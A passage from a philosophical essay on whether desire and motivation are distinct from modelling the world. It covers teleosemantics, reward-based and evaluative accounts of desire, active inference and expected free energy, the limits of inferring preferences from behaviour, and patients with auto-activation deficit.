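The dial of a thermostat probably qualifies as directive. Manufacturers keep making dials because they bring rooms to the temperatures people choose, and a particular setting gets its function in the same way as the chameleon's colour. Ward (2026) sets a higher standard, on which a directive state is a representation only if it contributes to an outcome in a way that is separable from any particular behaviour, since the point of positing a representation is to explain how a system reaches the same outcome under varying conditions. The dial probably fails this standard because it can only turn a furnace on or off. The raised temperature target of a person with a fever is a better candidate, because it can make her shiver, curl up and ask for another blanket.

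Some regulators have no part that could be an instruction. For example, the speed at which Watt's governor settles depends on its weights and linkage and on the engine's load, and none of these represents that speed.

### States that describe and direct at once

When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks, and they run to her. The call means both that there is food here and that they should come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to running, without the chick first forming a belief about the food, consulting a desire to eat and working out what to do. She names such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thinks that many states inside animals are of this kind.

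A pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes a situation and directs action, is simpler than a separate belief and desire, because an animal needs some capacity for inference to combine those two. Millikan expects that separate beliefs and desires evolved later, from states that did both.

Human intentions may still both describe and direct. A woman who intends to be in Leeds on Thursday relies on that intention to get to the station, and also to conclude that she can't have lunch in London that day. It would be wasteful for her brain to store the same fact about Thursday twice. The description and the instruction have the same content in her intention, but different contents in the hen's call.

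Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if teleosemantic theories accept pushmi-pullyu states, which both describe the world and direct action, they imply that every representation is such a state. If so, no representation would only describe, and modelling and motivating could only be contrasted as two aspects of the same states.

Moral philosophers have proposed a more controversial candidate, the *besire*, which is both a belief and a desire. Hume's critics think that judging an act unjust can by itself stop a person from doing it, and such a judgement might be a besire. The standard objection is that a person can lose either the belief or the desire and keep the other. For example, after months of depression, a man may still believe that he ought to visit his mother but no longer feel any inclination to go.

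*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) raises another objection to any view on which desires represent the world as beliefs do. It uses Avery Archer's example of someone who wants to smoke but believes she has no reason to. On such a view, she disagrees with herself about a fact. But her craving lingers despite the evidence and grows as she imagines the cigarette, unlike one side of a factual dispute, and she can't seriously argue that smoking must be worthwhile because she wants to do it. Alex Gregory, who thinks desires are beliefs about reasons, points out that a person can have reasons both for and against doing something. This explains how two desires can conflict without contradiction, but it doesn't help with the smoker, who believes she has no reason to smoke.

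These objections don't apply to the hen's call, because the call describes only where the food is. A single state can therefore be both a model and a motive, but the numbered argument works only if they are different states.

### What counts as a reward

Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, holds that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. Suppose a boy wants his father's approval. When he sees his father smile, his brain produces a learning signal, and he becomes more likely to repeat what he had just done when he is in similar situations. For Schroeder, the boy's desire is this link between representing approval and learning. The desire usually causes him to feel pleasure at the smile and to try to earn another, but it could exist without these effects.

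Schroeder bases his account of desire on neuroscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Carolyn Morillo agree that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of much of what we associate with desire. Morillo identifies this system's activity with pleasure, and so identifies desires with episodes of pleasure. Schroeder thinks the activity is a form of learning that causes pleasure.

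The account explains well why a desire can stay the same while its effects vary. A father is slower to help his daughter when he is exhausted, and the thought of a dog biting her may upset him more than the thought of her catching chickenpox, even if he thinks both would harm her about equally. It seems wrong to say that he cares less about her welfare when he is tired or when the danger is chickenpox. If the strength of a desire is its power to drive learning, that strength needn't change with his energy or feelings.

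On Schroeder's view, a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being moved to do anything about either. Many people would say that this is no longer desire. Schroeder can reply that desire is a natural kind, like water, whose underlying nature we have to discover. That approach is reasonable for studying people, in whom learning, pleasure and action usually go together, but it is less convincing for deciding what to say about creatures in which they occur separately.

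On this account, a desire involves a representation, but the same representation could also be part of a belief. It becomes part of a desire because of how it is used in learning. A creature that represents nothing therefore can't want anything. The thermostat doesn't have desires either, for the simpler reason that it learns nothing from reaching 21 degrees.

### Something that looks good

On the evaluative account, to desire p is to represent p as good in some way, though not necessarily morally good. The man with the radios doesn't desire to do what he does, on this account, because he sees nothing good in it.

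In the simplest version, desiring p is believing that p is good. David Lewis showed in 1988 that this conflicts with a standard form of decision theory, in which beliefs and desires have degrees. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she will go to a school meeting and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that going would be good. Let the value of going be 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. How much she wants to go is the average value of the ways going might turn out, which is 0.5. So far, her desire matches her belief that going would be good.

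She then learns that one of the four possible combinations, staying away when going would not have been good, is false. The other three are now equally likely, and going would be good in two of them, so her belief rises to two thirds. Her desire stays at 0.5, because the news removed only a case in which she doesn't go, and going is still good in one of the two cases in which she does. Her belief and desire no longer match, although she has reasoned perfectly.

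Stampe and Graham Oddie reply by changing the formula that connects desire with belief. They propose that to desire p is for p to *appear* good. A cigarette can look good to a smoker who believes that it isn't, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. This also answers part of the objection about the smoker's craving, since appearances often persist despite contrary evidence.

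A harder problem for the account is that people usually stop wanting something once they believe they have it. Pineda-Oliva gives the example of wanting to speak to one's boss about a rise. After the conversation the desire is gone, but having the conversation may still seem as good as before. If the desire were simply the appearance that the conversation is good, it should still be there.

Some desires seem to last longer. Pineda-Oliva says that the desire for a long and healthy life persists because the person hasn't finished satisfying it. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post, rejects the principle more generally. If someone works to bring something about, stops while it is the case and starts again when it no longer is, it is odd to think that her desire disappeared in between.

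Set points persist in this way. A thermostat set to 21 degrees keeps that setting when the room reaches 21 degrees, and the body goes on regulating the concentration of its blood after a drink. Thirst, by contrast, fades within minutes, before most of the water has reached the blood. If a desire ends when whoever has it believes it is satisfied, then thirst is a desire but the set point behind it isn't.

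Another difficulty is that rats want things, but it seems too much to say that they represent anything as good. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers suggests a simpler state that they might have. He argues that pleasure and displeasure carry information about adaptive value, which is roughly how good or bad something is for the animal's survival and reproduction. They convey this value as a matter of degree, without any concept of goodness. On his view, a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with some pleasure built in. When someone considers a swim, for example, her brain responds to the imagined swim with a degree of pleasure, which feeds into her decision.

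Carruthers concludes that desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. On his view, an animal whose brain overrates sugar has an incorrect desire for it. He thinks philosophers are mistaken in saying that the world should change to fit desires. He says this only of intentions and of an automatic urge to act that also forms part of a desire. He therefore treats the part of desire that matters for decisions as a kind of modelling.

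Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, draws on research into learning from reward to make the broader claim that minds represent both how things are and which states of affairs are better or worse, and use these evaluations to select what to do and attend to. She considers the stronger claim that evaluation comes before perception and thought, but thinks the evidence doesn't yet support it.

A set point alone isn't a desire on any of these views. A thermostat's dial fixes when the furnace lights, but nothing in the thermostat ranks 21 degrees above 15. A set point could still help produce evaluations. Haas mentions a proposal that people develop cognitive set points, such as being married or going to graduate school, and that reward is a by-product of computing how far they are from those set points. On that proposal, the evaluation lies in what the system does with that distance.

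### Hunger, thirst and a friend's recovery

The accounts agree more about ordinary cases than their definitions suggest. These cases include a newborn baby who turns towards the breast and sucks before it has any idea what food is, a thirsty hiker who knows there is a stream over the next hill, and a woman who wants her friend in another country to recover.

| | Disposition | Instruction | Reward | Apparent good |
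|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn's hunger | Yes, if sensing the breast is enough like believing | Yes, probably a state that also describes | Yes, if it represents the milk and learns from it | Yes, if pleasure is enough |
| Hiker's thirst | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wanting a friend to recover | Yes, if there is something she would do | Yes, even if she can't help | Yes, if news of recovery would drive learning | Yes |
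| Thermostat's set point | Only on the looser definition | Probably, but not if it must work through varied behaviour | No | No |
| Is a desire a representation? | Not necessarily | Yes | It is a use of one | Yes |

These verdicts are about the urge or the wish. A shortage of water in the body isn't by itself a desire on any of the four accounts. The patient under anaesthetic is short of water but has no disposition to drink, and the shortage doesn't represent drinking, reward it or make it look good.

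The hiker is the easiest case because she has all the features at once. The friend's recovery is harder for the dispositional account. If the woman is sure that nothing she could do would help, she is disposed to help only in the sense that she would if things were different. It is hard to say how different things could be before that claim becomes empty.

### Creatures that care about the weather and do nothing

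Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, imagined a race of creatures called the Weather Watchers. As *On Desire 2018. Part 19* quotes him, they are intelligent, have sensations, beliefs and desires, and are "profoundly interested in the local weather". But they are rooted to the ground and can't behave in any way, and they aren't even disposed to. One of them might hope all night for a clear morning and be delighted when the sun comes up. If such creatures are possible, a desire needn't involve a disposition to act.

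Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. They think that someone desires p only if there is some kind of action she doesn't believe to be useless for bringing p about. This condition also implies, counterintuitively, that if the woman is certain she can't help her sick friend, she doesn't desire the friend's recovery, although she may hope for it.

A milder reply is that the Weather Watchers do have the disposition, because they would clear the sky if they could. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if we allow conditions this broad, it will always make sense to say that a person with a desire has a disposition to act, whatever her desire is like. One could also count inner dispositions, such as a tendency to picture the sunrise or to feel low when clouds gather, but this gives up the idea that desire is essentially about action.

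On the other accounts, whether the Weather Watchers have desires depends on details that Strawson's story leaves out. If their ancestors could move, and had desires because desires guided their movements, then the descendants' desires might keep a function that they can no longer perform. If none of their ancestors could move, their hopes can't have the function of producing what they represent, so on Millikan's account they have no desires. On Schroeder's account, they can have desires if representing sunshine drives learning, perhaps by training what they attend to or imagine. If they don't learn in this way, they have no desires on his account, even if they feel delighted at dawn.

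The evaluative account handles the Weather Watchers most easily, because a clear morning appears good to them. Strawson himself thinks that desire is tied to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Weather Watchers refute the dispositional account but finds little argument for this tie. The example shows at most that desire doesn't require action, which leaves open what it does require.

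*On Desire 2018. Part 19* grants that Weather Watchers are possible, but argues that nobody would have a reason to attribute desires to them, since we use desires to explain what agents do. This is a problem only for observers, because a Weather Watcher who longs for the sun has her own evidence of that desire.

If desire means a state that tends to move its owner, the Weather Watchers have none by definition. But they clearly have something that a thermostat lacks, even though they regulate nothing outside themselves. So even if motivation is part of regulation, it doesn't follow that caring is part of it too.

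### A forecaster with no wants

Suppose the Weather Watchers stop caring about anything. They still see, remember and predict, but no weather pleases them, bothers them or seems better than any other. They are now the perfect modeller that wants nothing. Do they still believe that it will rain?

Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of what it does. A belief arises from perception, leads to other beliefs, and combines with desires to produce action. Stalnaker defined belief as the counterpart of desire. On his account, a person believes p if she is disposed to do what would usually get her what she wants, supposing that p and her other beliefs were true.

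On that definition the forecasters have no beliefs, because they have no dispositions to act. Giving them limbs that twitched at random wouldn't help. They would then trivially count as believing everything, because they have no desires that a movement could fail to satisfy. "Belief" and "desire" would depend on each other for their meaning, as "buyer" and "seller" do, so a mind with beliefs but no desires would make no more sense than a market with buyers but no sellers.

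Millikan reaches a similar result by a different argument. A belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet is true under the condition that lets it guide its owner successfully, for instance in staying dry. A descriptive state that could never combine with a goal would have no use, and it is hard to see how it could have acquired a function. But a modeller's function could depend on somebody else's goals. Farmers might breed the forecasters and scan their brains to know when to bring in the hay before a storm. The forecasters' states would then have a function because of what the farmers want.

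The strongest conceptual objection to a mind that only models is that beliefs need desires. If they do, a system without desires may contain accurate records, but it has no beliefs. Anyone who says that the mind is whatever does the modelling would then have to accept either that a mind can lack beliefs or that it also needs desires.

The best reply is that a belief's links to evidence and inference could be enough to determine what it is. *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* notes that functionalists may identify states by their relation to sensory input, to other mental states or to action, so they don't have to require a link to action. A forecaster sees dark clouds in the west. It remembers that such clouds usually bring rain within hours, concludes that it will rain by evening, and expects the stream to rise overnight. When the evening stays dry, it gives up that conclusion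 and trusts such clouds a little less as a sign of rain, and it is natural to say that it has changed its mind.

Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why the forecaster's state is about rain, and not about falling air pressure or the pattern of light on its eyes, which tend to occur with rain. Desire would help to settle this. If a man takes an umbrella to stay dry, his success depends on the rain, whatever the pressure does. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues has a similar gap, since it can be used to attribute beliefs only once somebody has supplied a goal. But if a forecaster has enough connected states, its inferences can partly settle what each state is about. If the pressure falls and the ground stays dry, it treats its forecast as wrong and its reading of the pressure as right, so the two states have different contents.

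The forecaster also has to select which inferences to draw, because endless conclusions follow from the sight of a cloud and almost all are useless. People do much of this selecting through evaluation. Haas cites evidence that reward guides attention more precisely than location or conspicuousness does. A forecaster with no preferences could instead follow a fixed routine, updating its forecast for each valley in turn every hour. It would then be regulating its own thinking, but this regulation would be no closer to wanting than the thermostat's is.

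So the objection doesn't show that modelling requires desire. The forecaster has states that represent how the world is, responds to evidence and corrects itself. Whether these states are beliefs depends on how much of a belief's usual role they must fill, and functionalists can reasonably disagree about that. The forecaster does seem directed at one end, reducing its own errors, and on predictive accounts of the mind all wanting begins there.

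## Whether wanting reduces to predicting

*Predictive processing* is a family of theories on which all the brain does is predict the signals from its senses and reduce the difference between those predictions and the signals that arrive. It does this constantly, either by changing the prediction or by acting to change the world. If these theories are right, a desire is a prediction that its owner makes true by acting, and a single state both models and regulates. The second premise of the numbered argument, that regulation is distinct from modelling, would then be false.

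Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of a hungry rat that presses a lever. The usual explanation is that the rat wants food and believes the lever delivers it. On the predictive account, the rat presses because it expects to press, and it expects to press because it expects its hunger to end.

Bodily movement works in a similar way on this account. To reach for a mug, the brain predicts the signals it would receive from the muscles and joints if the hand were already there. The prediction is false, and reflexes correct the error by moving the arm. This works only if the brain gives the prediction high *precision*, which is its weight relative to the incoming evidence. If the precision were low, the brain would register that the hand is still on the table.

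### Writing a preference as a probability

Active inference adds what an agent needs to choose between plans. The agent has a *generative model* of the world, which gives the probability of each observation in each state and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. It uses this model to work out Q(s|a), the probability of each state s if it takes action a. A second distribution, C(s), represents the agent's preferences by assigning higher probabilities to states it prefers more.

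Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, explain that the agent chooses actions so as to minimise its *expected free energy*, G:

G(a) = Σ Q(s|a) ln [Q(s|a) / C(s)] + Σ Q(s|a) H[P(o|s)]

The first sum is the *risk*, which measures how far the distribution of states the agent predicts diverges from the distribution it prefers. It is zero only when the two are identical. The second sum is the *ambiguity*, the average entropy of the observations o in the states the agent expects to reach. It is high when the agent expects to reach states where its observations give it little information about which state it is in.

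Suppose an animal can always tell whether it is fed or hungry, so ambiguity is zero. Its preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. An action that leaves it fed with probability 0.8 has a risk of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) An action that leaves it fed with probability 0.3 has a risk of about 1.03 nats, so the animal prefers the first action. But certain food has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, so the animal also prefers an 80 per cent chance of food to certain food.

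Da Costa and colleagues also write the risk as the expected surprise of the states minus their entropy, which makes this result easier to understand. "Surprise" here means −ln C(s), which is large for states the agent doesn't prefer. The term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

| Chance of food | Expected surprise | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
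| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Guaranteed food has the lowest expected surprise, but it has no entropy to subtract. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) splits expected free energy differently, into information gain and utility, both of which the agent tries to increase. In this example, the entropy is the information gain. The animal accepts some chance of hunger because it will learn something from an outcome it can't foresee.

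Someone with an ordinary desire for food, and no other desire that affects the choice, takes the option that is certain to provide food. The animal instead treats 0.9 as a rate to match, as a good forecaster would. Some human wants are a little like that, such as wanting curry often but not every night, but hunger usually isn't.

The mismatch shrinks as the preferences become more extreme. Da Costa and colleagues convert rewards into preferences by making C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)), where R(s) is the reward in a state and β is how strongly the agent is motivated to reach the best states. If being fed has a reward of 1 and being hungry 0, a β of about 2.2 gives the animal's preferred probability of being fed, 0.9. Once that probability rises above about 0.92, the animal prefers certain food to the 80 per cent chance.

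Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, an agent that plans one step ahead chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For longer plans, the standard method can fail because it also counts later actions that the agent would never choose. A recursive version avoids this problem by assuming that the agent will keep choosing well. Active inference can therefore reproduce ordinary reward-seeking, but only in the limit where all of C's probability is on the best states. If C is a prediction, the hungry animal would then be predicting that it will never be hungry, which no animal could have learned from experience.

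A flat preference distribution, with 0.5 for fed and 0.5 for hungry, doesn't make an animal indifferent to food. It gives certain food a risk of 0.69 nats and a coin toss for food a risk of zero, so the animal would prefer the toss. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent without preferences about something as preferring whatever it predicts, which makes the risk zero for every action. The forecaster with no wants would be like this about everything. However good its model was, risk would never give it a reason to choose one action over another, though it might still seek information to reduce ambiguity.

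Ambiguity can also change what an agent with preferences does. Suppose the 80 per cent chance of food lies in fog so thick that the animal gets one of two equally likely readings whether it is fed or not. The ambiguity is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which brings the total to about 0.74. Certain food in clear air becomes the better option. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes an environment where observations fully reveal the hidden state of the food only at a food source. Minimising ambiguity therefore drives the agent towards food, independently of any preference for eating, and an observer would probably think it was hungry.

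Another choice is whether the preferences concern states of the world or observations of them, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives a formula for each. If the woman who wants her distant friend to recover has preferences about observations, a forged letter with good news would satisfy them completely, but only the friend's recovery would satisfy preferences about states.

### The dark room

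According to a standard objection, an agent that only wanted to avoid prediction errors would find a dark room and stay there, because nothing would happen and it could predict everything perfectly. People don't live like this, so they must want something besides accurate predictions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has made this objection, and *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies that surprise is always relative to a model, which varies between species and between individuals.

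*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* puts the same point mathematically, by separating the entropy of an agent's states from their entropy given the agent's model. The states of an agent in a dark room have low entropy, but they may be very surprising given its model. For example, if a woman's model gives darkness at noon a probability of 0.05, its surprise is about 3 nats. For a bat whose model gives it a probability of 0.95, the surprise is about 0.05 nats. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also mentions that a bat, unlike a person, might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

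This answers the objection as stated. But suppose the woman has been in a dark cell for a year. If she learned from experience as a forecaster does, she would come to expect darkness at noon, and it would stop surprising her. Yet she can be certain that tomorrow will be dark and still long to get out. If an expectation makes her try the door, a year of contrary evidence must have left it unchanged, and such a state may not be a prediction.

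### An optimistic theory and a theory with preferences

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that the literature has conflated two theories that explain motivation differently. In the optimistic version, all the states are belief-like. The agent has *optimistic priors*, stubborn expectations that its needs will be met, such as that its stomach will be full and its temperature about 37 degrees. When it grows hungry in the dark room, its expectation of a full stomach produces prediction errors. Since it won't give up the expectation, it has to go and eat.

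In one simulation of this kind, published by Karl Friston and colleagues in 2009, the agent first experienced the right sequence of movements without being able to intervene. Once it could act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned. The simulation shows how a prediction can drive behaviour, but the prediction already contained the solution.

The philosopher Colin Klein has raised a harder problem about learning what is worth doing. Suppose a man's drinking depends on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence could easily revise this prediction, a long walk when he was thirsty and had no water would count against it and make him less likely to drink. If nothing could revise it, he would keep drinking his tap water after learning that it was contaminated. He could add an exception for contaminated water, but he would need another for every other situation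 in which he shouldn't drink. If his desires were separate from his predictions, he would only need to stop wanting the tap water, and could keep his beliefs about what water is like and where to find it.

Andy Clark, a philosopher who helped develop predictive processing, defends doing without desires as a separate kind of state in *Beyond desire?* (2020). He thinks desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which bring about actions. These beliefs include predictions of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, whether in the next second or the next decade, and their precision determines how strongly they move us. On this view, wanting a swim is partly predicting the cold water, with enough precision that going to the beach is the easiest way to remove the prediction error. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) also defends a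 predictive account, in which the brain prioritises certain predictions, called "first priors".

A prediction's priority explains why it wins out over others, but the priority also needs explaining. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent raises the precision of whichever prediction suits it, the theory has reintroduced desire. They also ask what an optimistic agent would do when faced with two equally attractive courses of action with equal precision, like the donkey between two bales of hay. If a defender replied that some deeper prediction always breaks the tie, they would be inferring the agent's preferences from whatever it did, which leaves no room for someone to act against her strongest desire.

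The predictive view is more convincing about how a motive produces a movement. A motive has to start an action, guide it towards its goal and keep it under control when conditions change. A man who intends to climb a ladder, for example, must get his foot onto the first rung, follow an overall pattern of movement, and adjust if the ladder shifts. In one version of the predictive theory, his motive does this by generating predictions of the sights and bodily sensations of climbing, and by directing his attention to the signals that matter. This would explain why merely seeing a ladder doesn't make people climb it, but not why the man wants to be on the roof.

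Yon and colleagues think that even control is hard to explain if a single state has to be both belief and desire. While a woman reaches for a mug, she needs to represent where her hand is and where she wants it to be, and one prediction can't do both at once. Adjusting precision doesn't help, because giving the prediction more weight means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. On this account, she would be partly blind to her own movement until she had finished it. Yet people can monitor a reach as they make it, and correct it if something unexpectedly pushes their arm. *Active inference and speech motor control* takes up this objection and agrees that people clearly do both.

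Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they object to the idea that no level does. They also cite people with addictions who feel compelled to take drugs they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. A defender of the optimistic version can assign different predictions to different levels, with one for where the hand is and another for where it will be. But once one prediction changes with the evidence and the other drives action, the theory again has two kinds of state.

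In the version of active inference with preferences, an agent's beliefs are separate from its desires, as Hume thought people's are. Junker and colleagues trace this version to a 2015 paper in which Friston and colleagues introduced expected free energy. The agent has two tables of probabilities, A for what it will observe in each state and B for how its actions change those states. A third table, C, holds its preferred outcomes. If an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue but explores a world where everything is blue, it changes A until it expects blue everywhere. C stays the same, so the agent still prefers red.

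Some of the theory's founders nevertheless describe C as a set of beliefs. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston say that an agent's preference for a course of action becomes a belief about what it will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution. How the agent uses such a distribution determines whether it should fit the world or the world should fit it. C is a desire by this direction-of-fit test, because the agent uses it as the standard for choosing between plans, and finding blue everywhere doesn't count against it.

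Keeping preferences in a separate table, C, doesn't make them desires if C only records what usually happens. In simulations that Sajid and colleagues published in 2021, the agent learns its preferences from how often it observes each outcome, using the same kind of updating as for its beliefs. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles.

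Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive theories face a dilemma. With only a single kind of state, they have trouble explaining how people choose and learn what to value. Adding desire-like states that change in their own way would explain these things, but would give up the simplicity that attracted people to these theories. In his dissertation, *How We Think* (2025), Junker goes further and says that a complete account of agency needs the distinction between beliefs and desires.

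The first option hasn't been refuted, because someone may yet explain precision without relying on desires. But the success of the mathematics isn't evidence for it, since the models that plan well have a separate C. The second premise of the numbered argument survives for those models. However, C is part of the same predictive system as the model, which makes it hard to assign one to the mind and the other to the body.

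A more general argument for explaining behaviour without desires comes from the *free energy principle*, which holds that any system that keeps itself in existence will appear to model and predict its surroundings. Yon and colleagues note that this covers bacteria and birch trees as well as brains. Friston has sometimes concluded that there are no goals or rewards as such. But if the principle only means that one can describe these systems *as if* they were predicting, it doesn't determine what is inside them. A shopper could fit the same description as a birch tree and still have desires.

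### Why behaviour can't settle it

Watching an agent may not show how much of its behaviour comes from what it expects and how much from what it wants. This problem arises even in ordinary decision theory, where choices depend on probability multiplied by utility.

Suppose a postman can save time by taking a path past a house with a dog. If he thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the dog is loose and will bite him, and a bite would be a loss of 4, the path has an expected loss of 2. If he thinks the chance is 0.2 but a bite would be a loss of 10, the expected loss is also 2. Either way, he takes the path only when the time he saves is worth more than 2, so we can't tell from his route whether he thinks bites are likely or thinks they are terrible.

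This works for any number of choices. The expected utility of an action is Σ p(s)u(s,a), where p(s) is the probability of a state and u(s,a) is the utility of the action in that state. One can multiply each state's probability by a positive number and divide every utility in that state by the same number. The number can differ between states, but the new probabilities must add up to 1. Each product p(s)u(s,a) then stays the same, and so does every choice.

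A bet avoids the problem only if we assume that money is worth the same to the postman whether or not the dog is loose. On that assumption, if he will pay up to £5 for a ticket that pays £10 when the dog is loose, he presumably thinks the chance is a half. But he would also pay up to £5 if he thought the chance was a fifth and valued money four times as much on days when the dog is loose. That would be a strange thing to want, and it is reasonable to dismiss it, but we would be relying on a view about what postmen are like, because his choices don't rule it out.

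In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a broader result about an observer trying to infer what an agent wants. The observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching for longer won't help. The observer tries to split the policy into a *reward function*, which scores actions in each state, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

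Different interpretations of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour. If a woman always buys tea and never coffee, the natural interpretation is that she prefers tea and is competent at getting it. But she might want nothing, and have a planner that produces tea-buying whatever the rewards are. She might have a reward function that gives her 1 point for doing exactly what she does at each moment, and a planner that takes the most rewarding action available. Or she might hate everything she does, and have a planner that always picks the least rewarding action.

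Simplicity does not favour the natural interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Once the policy is available, a few short operations can construct the strange interpretations, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible interpretation also adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

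These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible interpretation was shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible interpretation is more complex than the strange ones because it has to include a lot about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

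People still often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they didn't get from observation alone. Observation alone also can't settle the postman's case, because his exaggerated fear that the dog is loose could be a fault in his planner or a sign of how much he minds being bitten. Richens and colleagues could recover a world model from an agent's choices because they set its goals themselves. An observer who doesn't know the goals has to assume something about them, or about how well the agent pursues them.

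Behaviour alone can't show whether the optimistic version or the version with preferences is correct. If a woman walks to the kitchen, she may be acting to fulfil a prediction of lunch that resists revision, or choosing the action that best matches a separate preference. With the right precisions and exceptions, the first process could produce the same behaviour as the second.

### What internal evidence could show

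An observer who can look inside the agent has more evidence, because a belief and a desire should change for different reasons. If the postman learns that the dog's owner has moved away, whatever represents the chance of a bite should change, but whatever represents how bad a bite would be should not. If he starts taking a medicine that makes wounds dangerous, the reverse should happen. If his brain has only one quantity, his overall reluctance to use the path, either event would change it, and nothing inside him would record which one had happened.

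Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, describe a separation of this kind from within the predictive approach, using the example of choosing a dessert in a restaurant. Whether to take it from the trolley or ask a waiter depends on what works there, so learning that it is buffet day changes the answer. Whether the dessert is worth having depends on other things, such as low blood sugar, a diet or a birthday. Either judgement can change without the other. They associate the judgement about how to get the dessert with areas towards the top and sides of the front of the brain, and the judgement about its worth with areas lower down and nearer the middle.

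This is evidence against a single undivided state, although Pezzulo and colleagues don't present it that way. They treat an outcome's value as the logarithm of its prior probability, so they still count value as a belief. They also think the two systems constantly interact, and that the motivational one sets how much weight goals receive in the control of action. Separate brain areas only suggest separate kinds of state, because the number of areas need not match the number of kinds.

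Timing and learning would be better evidence. If recordings showed a person's brain representing both the actual and intended positions of her hand at the same moment, while she corrected a disturbed reach, a single prediction couldn't be representing both. An experimenter could also make an outcome much more common without making it any better. If the person came to expect it more but wanted it no more than before, her preferences, unlike the spaghetti eater's, would not be a record of how often outcomes occur.

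The test is easier to carry out in a simulated agent. A programmer can swap the values for red and blue in C and check what the agent predicts for each action. If the predictions stay the same but the agent now heads for blue, what it wants was separate from what it predicts. The programmer can then make everything in the world red, leave C alone, and see whether the agent keeps looking for blue after it has learned of the change.

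## How modelling and motivation come apart in people and animals

Strokes, drugs and genetic engineering sometimes remove most of an animal's motivation but leave much of its knowledge. Experimenters can also change what an animal's body needs, for example by making it thirsty, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. They cannot swap two values in a person's brain as a programmer can in a simulated agent.

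### Patients who act only when prompted

Auto-activation deficit can follow damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes patients who no longer act, think or feel much spontaneously, but who respond normally to outside prompts. The patients typically say that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

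One such patient, LD, was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) reports that after waking from a fifteen-day coma, he neither spoke nor started any activity unless someone stimulated him. His voice was weak, but he could raise it for a while if asked. He told his doctors that he had no feelings, but might have some in an exceptionally intense situation.

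A patient like this might no longer value anything, or he might value things without being moved to get them. *Disconnecting force from money* reports an experiment that helps to tell these possibilities apart. The experimenters tested thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit and thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine in the basal ganglia and often causes apathy. In one task, the experimenters told the patients how hard to squeeze a handle. In the other, the patients could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured the patients' skin conductance, which increases when people sweat with excitement.

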